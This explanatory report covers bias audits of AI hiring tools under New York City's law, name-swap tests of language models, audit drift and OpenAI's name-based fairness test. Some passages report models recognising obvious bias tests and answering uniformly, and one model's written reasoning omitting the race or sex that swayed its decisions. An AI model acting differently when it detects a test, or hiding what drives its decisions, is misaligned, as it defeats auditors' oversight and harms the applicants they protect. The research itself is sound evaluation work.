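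The case for the law is that outsiders had almost no figures of this kind before it. Gerchick and colleagues could build a public dataset, and catch the impossible ratios and random scores, only because companies had to publish. At least 11 firms have carried out these audits, so some auditors now have experience. One of them, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the reports in the sample. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it has since told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The law may also have changed behaviour without any fines. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may not have helped applicants, because the recruiters who took over may be just as biased and nobody audits them.

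"Theatre" seems the right word for the green dashboards and the verdicts of "passed", but too strong for the law as a whole, because the law also produced evidence against itself, which a show put on for the public would not normally do. The law has not produced any sign that hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

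Legislators elsewhere can copy the useful part of New York City's law and fix much of the rest. Illinois already takes a more direct approach, with amendments to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. These prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). For laws that rely on audits, Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations. Several would cost little: a public register of audits, a standard machine-readable format, a ban on overwriting old reports, and results given as ranges that allow for missing data. They also recommend requiring employers to register an audit before using a covered tool, which would make a missing audit much easier to spot.

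Their other proposals would cost more or cause more argument. They want auditors to have deeper access to the tools, test for bias against more groups, explain how they combined their data and measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also want any verdict to follow published guidelines, and each report to explain who at the company is responsible for acting on it. They do not propose a pass mark. Adding one would probably be a mistake while auditors can still use invented data, since a company at risk of failing would have even more reason to choose it. Gerchick and colleagues expect that even all ten changes would not be enough, partly because an applicant is usually assessed by several tools and people on the way to a job, and an audit of one tool covers only one of those assessments.

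## Name-swap tests of language models that judge applicants and founders

New York's bias audits depend on records of real applicants, many of whom don't give their race or sex. A low impact ratio also can't show whether a tool reacted to a person's group or to something else in the application. A name-swap test avoids both problems, because the tester invents the applicants and changes only their names. The tester doesn't need an employer's permission. Academics have run most of the published tests, usually on general-purpose models rather than commercial hiring products.

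### From fictitious résumés to language models

Economists first used the method on employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names typical of White Americans and some under names typical of Black Americans. Résumés with White names got about 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

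Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the second experiment with language models in place of the employers. They made up four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave the model one candidate at a time, along with the company, job title and location, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

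The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so asking twice about the same candidate would have told them little. Other testers leave some randomness in and ask the model about each case many times.

Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers carry information about bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, out of 24,024. The gap is therefore:

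(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

A model that marks down Black, Hispanic and White names equally would pass an ordinary name-swap test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name and found that some models scored named versions lower than the nameless one, while others scored them higher. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adds candidates who don't suit the job, to check whether a tool wrongly promotes unqualified people as well as whether it wrongly demotes qualified ones. The paper sorts results into pass, investigate and fail, with thresholds calibrated to the four-fifths rule.

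### How many decisions a test needs

Small gaps require large tests. Suppose a model selects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another. The tester accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The number of decisions needed for each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50 and 48 percent takes about 9,800 decisions per group (7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004). A one-point gap would take about four times as many.

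This formula assumes that the two groups of applicants are independent. Matched pairs need far fewer decisions, because most of the factors that make decisions vary are the same within each pair. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8 percent of pairs, and at that rate about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect a two-point gap.

Running a test more times doesn't make up for using too few names. If a tester uses one Black name and one White name 10,000 times each, the result may apply only to those two names.

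Outside auditors may also have a limited number of queries. *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't fix the number of queries in advance. The auditor sets a tolerance for the gap, keeps comparing how well the evidence fits a compliant system and a non-compliant one, and stops once it fits one clearly enough better than the other. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions can save many queries for some fairness measures, but it helps little when the true gap is close to the tolerance.

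### Which group the models favour

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points. OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for sex bias favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

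The researchers suggest that developers, in aligning their models, first overcorrected the bias in the training data and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their before-and-after comparison includes only one earlier model.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable bias in either direction. They put 40 names on 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was too small to meet the researchers' standard.

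A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not the smallest. For rankings, only the hiring results ruled out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research. The triage results are the weakest. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles, reports that a clinician objected to its yes-or-no version of triage because real triage decides who goes first and doesn't turn patients away.

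These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each model, and most of the gaps they found were around one point or less. A one-point gap in one model could easily disappear in an average over five models and 12 profiles. But small gaps and averaging can't explain the next result, in which gaps reached 12 percent.

### What realistic detail changes

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started from older tests in which telling a model not to discriminate had removed nearly all the measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks changed the names on real résumés from IT workers and included one of four anti-discrimination instructions every time. The models showed little bias in this plain version of the test.

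The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's description, the gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 percent to 11 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percent. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The phrases praising diversity in Meta's description don't seem to explain the gap, which was about as large after the researchers deleted them.

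Getting the models to reason before answering removed the gap in this setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on a résumé changed with the candidate's group, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed the bias.

Taking names off résumés may not be enough either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal more than race, but a correction aimed specifically at race greatly reduced the gap. To make the correction, the researchers find the pattern of activity inside the model that differs between, for example, Black and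 White names, and set it to the midpoint whenever the model runs. This kept gaps below 2.5 percent but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 3.7 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most employers that rent a commercial model don't have.

Adding detail does not always increase bias. Gao and colleagues also gave the company, job title and location, and mostly found much smaller gaps. Karvonen and Marks conclude that the combinations are unpredictable. Their scenarios mostly left out the job description, so their results don't show what the models would do in a real hiring process. An employer would do best to test the exact prompt it intends to use.

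### Ranking, rating and what a name signals

Lukk tested models on requests for charitable aid and found that they favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. They did find that the first candidate on a list gained about 0.11 of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or sex that they measured.

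The researchers also found that the models usually recognise an obvious test. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When the researchers asked in a separate session what these requests were for, the models called them tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Such ties don't show how a model treats applicants who really differ. So the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models then described the task as a bias test without being asked only 2 percent of the time.

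*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of tests, running ten on the same ten models. Eight detected gender bias. The other two, which use direct questions about stereotypes, found almost nothing because the models have learned to answer "unknown" or "equal". The tests' rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

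The direction of the bias also differed between tests. Models mostly favoured women when choosing between equally good candidates, but followed the usual male stereotypes when writing freely or working out whom a pronoun referred to. Adding six weaker models made some tests more reliable, but their rankings still did not agree. This suggests that the tests measure different things, though each had only 12 to 40 questions about gender, and the study could only have detected strong agreement. A company that chooses a model because it came top in one fairness test probably learns very little about how the model would do in another.

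A name is also an imprecise signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises research on 14.8 million prompts, which found that the choice of demographic cue can change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to guess users' race from such cues. Given names that should signal a Black user, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 even less often. A model might still react to an association it doesn't state, as the silent reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's experiment shows. But if a model barely associates the name with a race, a test that finds no gap is weak evidence of how it would treat someone whose race is obvious from the rest of the application.

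Names also signal social class, as *AgentFairBench* points out, so some of the gap between an Emily and a Lakisha may reflect class rather than race. This distinction matters more to people trying to explain or fix the bias than to the applicant, who loses the interview either way.

### Passing a test and still discriminating

All of these tests examine decisions made by a model. Many employers will instead ask a model to summarise applications and leave the decision to a person, a use that New York's law seems not to cover. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows how a summariser could pass a standard fairness test and still cause people to miss out on interviews.

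Researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made four copies of each, with typical White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small language models summarised them. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the new one. Llama 2 got the highest average score, and no model's scores differed by more than about 0.02 between groups. Based on these scores, a company could reasonably have chosen Llama 2 and reported that it was fair.

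Another language model, in the hiring manager's role, then used the summaries to decide whom to interview. With Llama 2's summaries, it selected White candidates at a 5 percent higher rate than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the résumés were identical. With summaries from Gemma 2, a smaller model with slightly lower ROUGE scores, the largest gap was under 2 percent.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers hid the names while Llama 2 wrote the summaries and restored them before the hiring decision. The gap shrank considerably, so most of the bias came from the summaries rather than the simulated manager's reaction to the names. More specific measures could have caught the problem. Gemma 2's summaries differed less between groups than Llama 2's in tone, length and how often they mentioned emotional intelligence or reliability, qualities that matter in a social worker. The important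 finding is the mismatch between the two measurements. The 5 percent does not estimate what would happen in a real office, because no human manager took part.

When a company can choose among fairness tests, it may arrive at one that makes a system look fair when it isn't. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. A company could do it deliberately, by running many tests and publishing the best result, or innocently, by stopping at the first test the system passes.

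In another of their experiments, seven models wrote questions designed to provoke offensive remarks about women, which the researchers put to four chatbots. Llama 3 did worst overall, but a company using only the questions written by Mistral's model would have concluded that it was the best. Conversation length also affected the comparisons. In a test for abuse of gay people, one version of Gemma 2 looked better than another on single questions but worse when the questions came in the middle of a longer conversation.

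A rule that requires "a bias test" without saying which therefore leaves the company a lot of freedom. Naming a single test would remove some of that freedom, but companies could then optimize for that test. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several tests suited to the actual task, which seems better if someone other than the company chooses them.

### How long an audit result lasts

New York accepts a bias audit for a year, but the provider of a model that an employer rents can change or withdraw it within that time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured whether results change over such a period by running the same test three times in 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

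Each model acted as a venture capital fund. It received a start-up's pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names covered two sexes and six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country. Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

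Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026 six models judged the original pitch again, plus five pitches from other industries.

The largest consistent effect was a preference for founders from elite universities. The table shows the size of this effect for the original pitch as the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the amounts vary.

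| Provider and model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google, Gemini Flash (2.0, then 3.7, then 3.8) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek (V3.1, then V4 Pro) | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large (2411, then 2512) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

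The preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Female founders also got more money than male founders in all 16 runs. So the 2025 audit's broad finding that these models favour elite graduates still held in 2026, but its detailed findings did not.

GPT-4.1 was the only one of the original four models still available under the same name a year later. Given byte-for-byte identical prompts in 2026, it favored elite graduates about a fifth less than it had in 2025, and its penalties for British and Chinese universities were smaller. In 2025 it also gave more to founders with French names than to those with White American names, but that difference had disappeared by 2026.

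The pattern of GPT-4.1's answers probably changed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference that chance would produce only about one time in 200 (p = 0.005). But when Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing nine effects, no single effect had clearly changed. The 2025 data also don't record which model actually answered. The study can't establish exactly how the answers changed, or whether OpenAI altered the model or only the way it ran.

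The other three original models could no longer be tested in the same way, because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the platform that Facchini used to reach DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it. An audit of the old version would have misled someone using the replacement. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's old model gave elite founders €30,435 more than others, while its newer model gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in how often elite and other founders received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33, which an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have missed, reporting an improvement. Mistral's preference more than doubled on the scale in the table even though the gap in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less.

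Results sometimes changed within five weeks. Between September and October, Claude's preference for elite graduates grew clearly even though the model's name stayed the same, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral's model showed no reliable change. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't tell whether Claude's shift was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs. In either case, a single test could mislead an auditor.

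Facchini also read the providers' documentation and contracts. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a standard model, and no contract guarantees that a model will stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users who kept requesting the old model would have had to read Google's changelog to find out.

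Elite education is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that favouring it is unfair. The study covers one task, and Facchini developed its main theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Facchini gives no number of weeks for which an audit stays valid, and there probably isn't one. Facchini instead proposes tying new audits to events, such as a provider's announcement that it is retiring or redirecting a model, and requiring every answer to identify the model version that produced it. Facchini also suggests testing a provider's successive models as a group, since the preference for elite graduates persisted from one to the next. Employers could adopt part of this now by choosing fixed versions where providers offer them and keeping the exact prompts and model names. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because it decides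 when the model changes.

### What the results mean in law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that produces an unjustified gap between groups. An employer can defend such a rule as necessary for the business. But Zollo and colleagues explain that the employer must give it up if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Gemma 2 might have been such an alternative in their experiment.

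New York's impact ratio measures the kind of gap that matters for disparate impact. A name-swap test is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, since only the name changes. It doesn't prove disparate treatment, which normally involves intent. For an algorithm, lawyers often take this to mean that race or sex must not be a direct input, and a name is not quite a direct input of either. The direction of the bias doesn't matter in principle. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof, so a White man could rely on the recent findings too.

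A name-swap test and an impact ratio can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. If a model selects 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of another, the impact ratio is 0.96, far above the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, even if a large name-swap test leaves no doubt that names affect the decisions. The same gap lowers the ratio more when few people are selected. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points, but the callback rate for Black names was only about 6.5 percent, so the ratio was roughly 0.67.

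The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints based on it. Applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. States can also act. California's regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

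The same article describes a Stanford study of more than four million real applications to 150 employers, which found that a leading hiring platform disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. About 40,000 more applications from qualified people in these groups would have advanced if the platform had recommended every group at the same rate. Most of the recent name-swap tests found the opposite for Black applicants. The platform may work differently from a chatbot, and real applicants differ in more than their names, including in ways that reflect earlier discrimination. A name-swap test removes those differences, so it can't detect a tool that penalises them.

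The most important court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 the court let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

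Workday has since argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply to the case. The judge called this "odd" because the argument would expose the California company to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The company now has to answer those claims, but the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

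## OpenAI's test of whether ChatGPT treats users differently by name

In October 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name. The name may appear in a draft email the user signed, or ChatGPT may have saved it from an earlier conversation. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI call their subject "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. Name-swap tests of hiring tools concern people whom somebody else is judging, whereas most people who use a chatbot want something for themselves, such as a cover letter, a bedtime story or help with homework.

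The study was an early attempt to test open-ended chat on requests people actually make. These conversations don't produce decisions such as whom to hire, so there are no selection rates to compare. The researchers had a second language model read pairs of answers and judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Diakopoulos would call this an evaluation rather than an audit because OpenAI was testing its own product.

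### How the test works

The test takes a real user's request and has ChatGPT answer it for imaginary users whose names suggest different sexes or races, while everything else stays the same. In one example, the user asked for a YouTube title that people would search for. GPT-3.5 gave "John" a title about life hacks and "Amanda" one about quick dinners.

A model grader, GPT-4o, then compares the two answers without being told which name received which. It judges whether the difference would be a harmful stereotype if the first answer went to a woman and the second to a man, and whether it would be one if the genders were reversed. Dinner recipes for the woman and life hacks for the man would probably count, but the reverse would not.

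Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtraction:

stereotype score = P(stereotype in the actual pairing) − P(stereotype in the reversed pairing)

Each P is the probability that the grader finds a harmful stereotype. If names have no effect on the answers, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

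The study covered six models and 66 tasks, using names associated with two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. To protect users' privacy, GPT-4o analysed the real conversations and gave the researchers only the overall patterns. The researchers could not check its judgements of those conversations directly, so they had GPT-4o and human raters judge the same set of public chats and compared the results.

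### The rates OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1 percent of all cases. In some subject areas, the rate for older models reached about 1 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased of the six models, and all the newer ones stayed below 1 percent on every task. Open-ended tasks with long answers produced the most stereotypes, and "Write a story" had the highest rate of any request tested. Answer quality, including accuracy, did not depend on the user's name.

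A rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 1,000 stereotyped answers in every million. The people who get them are unlikely to notice, because each person sees only one answer. OpenAI gives this as a reason for measuring such small effects.

GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ratings more than 90 percent of the time for gender stereotypes, and less often for racial and ethnic ones. GPT-4o also flagged fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but the weaker agreement on race makes that difference hard to interpret.

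### What developers have published since

OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, describes a version in which the user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o still grades the answers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its score was within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

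Other developers publish less, or something different. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) reviewed several technical reports in *Position*, which argues for better disclosure. Mistral's report on its Mixtral model gives results on two public tests, BBQ and BOLD. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions about people from different groups to measure how often a model falls back on a stereotype. Many of the questions can't be answered from the information given. In BOLD, a model finishes a sentence about a person or group. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 also mentions BBQ. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro concentrates on safety and review processes, and DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or nothing about bias.

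None of these results can be compared with OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT. OpenAI published the instructions it gave its models during the 2024 study, so outsiders can run similar tests on public chats, but they can't repeat the main measurement because it used private chats.

### The choice of requests and names

The 2024 figure of 0.1 percent is an average over requests that people made, so common tasks count for more than rare ones. This is a sensible way to estimate how often users encounter a stereotype, but it can hide a high rate in a task that few people use. The figures for separate tasks are therefore more useful to someone building a specific product, such as a story-writing app for children.

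For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used just over 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers to them. Difficult requests reduce the number of answers a tester needs. If 0.1 percent of answers are stereotyped, finding 100 of them takes about 100,000 answers, but if 1 percent are, it takes about 10,000. OpenAI considers its chosen requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it divides the score by 10 to estimate the rate in normal use.

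That division assumes that these requests are ten times as difficult as ordinary ones for every model. They were difficult for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and a new model may have different weaknesses. If GPT-5.5 had stopped stereotyping in fairy tales but started doing it in some task that GPT-4o mini handled well, the test would show an improvement. The results are decent evidence that GPT-5.5 did not get much worse on problems OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence of how often its users encounter stereotypes.

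The GPT-5.5 test also compares only male and female names, although the original study covered race as well. OpenAI acknowledges that even that study was limited to English, two genders and common American names. Dialect, a mention of a husband or a question about a mosque's opening hours can reveal much more about a user than a name does. A low score for names doesn't show how the model responds to those cues.

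A name-swap test also can't detect a stereotype that every user gets. If a model makes the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man in every story it writes, John and Amanda receive the same stereotype, so the score is zero.

### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

The best feature of OpenAI's 2024 study is its use of real requests, because there is evidence that artificial tests predict very little. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of test on models' stereotypes about occupations. They took three measures from earlier research: how often a model avoids gendered words, whether it favours one gender overall, and whether its choice of gender follows the stereotype for each job.

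Lum and colleagues applied these measures to the short, artificial prompts that researchers normally use, which they call "trick tests". They also applied the measures to three tasks closer to real use, in which the models wrote bedtime stories for children, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. Results on the trick tests did not correlate significantly with results on the realistic tasks. Using a trick test to pick the least biased model for a realistic task worked no better than picking at random.

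The study compared only a few models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. It also covered only gender and occupations, and it doesn't show that BBQ or BOLD fails in the same way. But it is up to the people who publish scores on artificial tests to show that those scores predict something, and Lum and colleagues found no evidence that they do in the area researchers have studied most.

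Realistic tasks are hard to score because they are open-ended and produce long answers. At OpenAI's scale, a machine has to read and judge those answers.

### A language model as a measuring instrument

Even a grader that agrees with human raters more than 90 percent of the time can badly misestimate how often a rare event occurs. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 pairs of answers contain a real stereotype, a rate of 0.1 percent, and that the grader catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless pairs. It would be right about 99 percent of the time, but it would flag 90 real stereotypes and 999 harmless pairs. More than nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes, and the estimated rate would be about 1.1 percent, roughly 11 times the true rate.

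The subtraction in OpenAI's method largely solves this problem. If the grader makes as many false alarms when the answers in each pair are swapped, it flags about 1,000 swapped pairs. Subtracting these from the 1,089 original flags leaves 89, or 0.089 percent, which is close to the true rate.

It can't make up for stereotypes that the grader misses. If the grader caught only half of the real ones, the same calculation would give 0.049 percent. The lower published rate for race could mean that ChatGPT stereotypes people less by race than by gender, or that GPT-4o misses racial stereotypes that human raters would see.

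Subtraction also doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists, which OpenAI says some users might welcome and others might not. A grader that labels every such story harmful will report more bias than one that labels them acceptable, and more data won't show which is right. OpenAI concedes that "harmful stereotype" needs a better definition. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters shows that it applies roughly the same idea of harm as they do, but construct validity also requires that idea to be right.

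The raters did not judge answers from GPT-5.5, which came out a year and a half after the study. Keeping GPT-4o as the grader makes it easier to compare new models with old ones, because a change in the score can't come from a change of grader. However, the new models' answers may differ from those people used to check GPT-4o's grading. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as the models it grades and may share some of their blind spots. Collecting new human ratings for each major model would be a fairly cheap way to check its grading, especially if somebody outside OpenAI chose the raters.

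### One model, opposite results

Even with a grader much simpler than GPT-4o, the result depends on what the tester asks the model to write. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, of the advertising company Criteo, showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The researchers had the model write about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women, each of whom was a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. The four writing tasks were a description of a job applicant, the continuation of a story, bullet points about an incident at work, and a personnel memo. Each task was worded five ways. The researchers ran each of the 320 prompts ten times, using two levels of randomness, which produced 3,200 texts. They counted a text as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "aggressive" and "fanatical".

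Averaged over all four tasks, the model treated the groups almost the same. The largest gap on any measure was six percentage points, in how often the texts used a gendered title, and the other gaps were within the researchers' 5 percent threshold. But the rate of stereotype words varied greatly from task to task.

| Writing task | Highest rate of stereotype words in any group | Above the 5 percent line? |
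|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | Yes |
| Story | 23% | Yes, for every group |
| Incident at work | 13% | Yes |
| Personnel memo | 4% | No, for any group |

Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that an auditor who used only stories would have flagged the model for every group, while one who used only memos would have flagged it for none, though both would have followed their methods correctly.

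The comparison with the averages is imperfect because the averages are gaps between groups, while the table shows how often each group's texts contained a stereotype word. A model that used "aggressive" equally often for everyone would have a gap of zero but could still cross the line for every group. Comparing gaps with gaps is fairer and leads to the same conclusion. In the stories, the groups' rates ranged from 13.5 to 23 percent, a gap of 9.5 points, according to the project page for *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026). In the memos, no group's rate was higher than 4 percent, so the gap was at most 4 points.

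Some of the other differences may be due to chance. There were 200 texts for each group and task, so the highest rate for job applicants represents 13 texts and the highest rate for memos represents 8. That difference of five texts puts the first task above the line and the second below it. When the researchers repeated part of the test with the same prompts and different random draws, the highest rate varied between 9.4 and 12.5 percent. That variation would not change the result with a 5 percent line, but it could with a 10 percent line.

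A word list is also a crude measure of stereotyping in fiction. Stories need conflict, and a villain or a dog can be "aggressive" without anyone stereotyping the main character. This probably explains some of the difference between stories and memos. But the list has an advantage over GPT-4o because anyone can read it, object to a word and count again.

The project page adds a smaller test of a Mistral model. The researchers gave it a sentence about Philippe and Elena, along with an irrelevant fact about each person's hobbies, and asked which of them was the manager. When the facts were meant to favour Elena, the model named her in 50 percent of its answers and Philippe in 26 percent. When its output was made more random, Philippe led by 28 percent to 26. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* presents this as a reversal, but the design allows only 50 answers for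 each setting, so Philippe led by 14 answers to 13, and it is safer to say that Elena's lead disappeared. The model also gave the same reason for opposite answers, naming Philippe in one and Elena in another because that person disliked travelling.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues want anyone who compares or releases a generative model, or claims to have made one fairer, to publish a "Fairness Card". This is a standard form that describes how they tested it. It has eight parts:

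1. The exact model and version, and any differences between the basic model and the product that people use.
2. The intended users and uses, and the uses the developer rules out.
3. The kinds of harm the test covers, and from whose point of view.
4. The groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women, and how the tester identified them.
5. The prompts, their different wordings, the randomness settings, the number of answers, and the treatment of refusals.
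6. The measures, the grader or instructions to human raters, and the reasons for any pass mark.
7. Any steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects.
8. Plans for monitoring the system after release.

Testers often discard refusals, but a model that refuses one group's requests more often than another's is treating that group worse. The paper cites research by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that refusal rates differ by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Refusals were close to zero in the Qwen test, so it adds no evidence of this problem.

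OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 already identifies the grader, explains how OpenAI chose the requests, and describes how it calculates the score. The report doesn't include the full set of requests, and OpenAI sets no score at which it would hold a model back. A Fairness Card would require OpenAI to describe its prompts and justify any threshold, but wouldn't require the threshold to be a good one.

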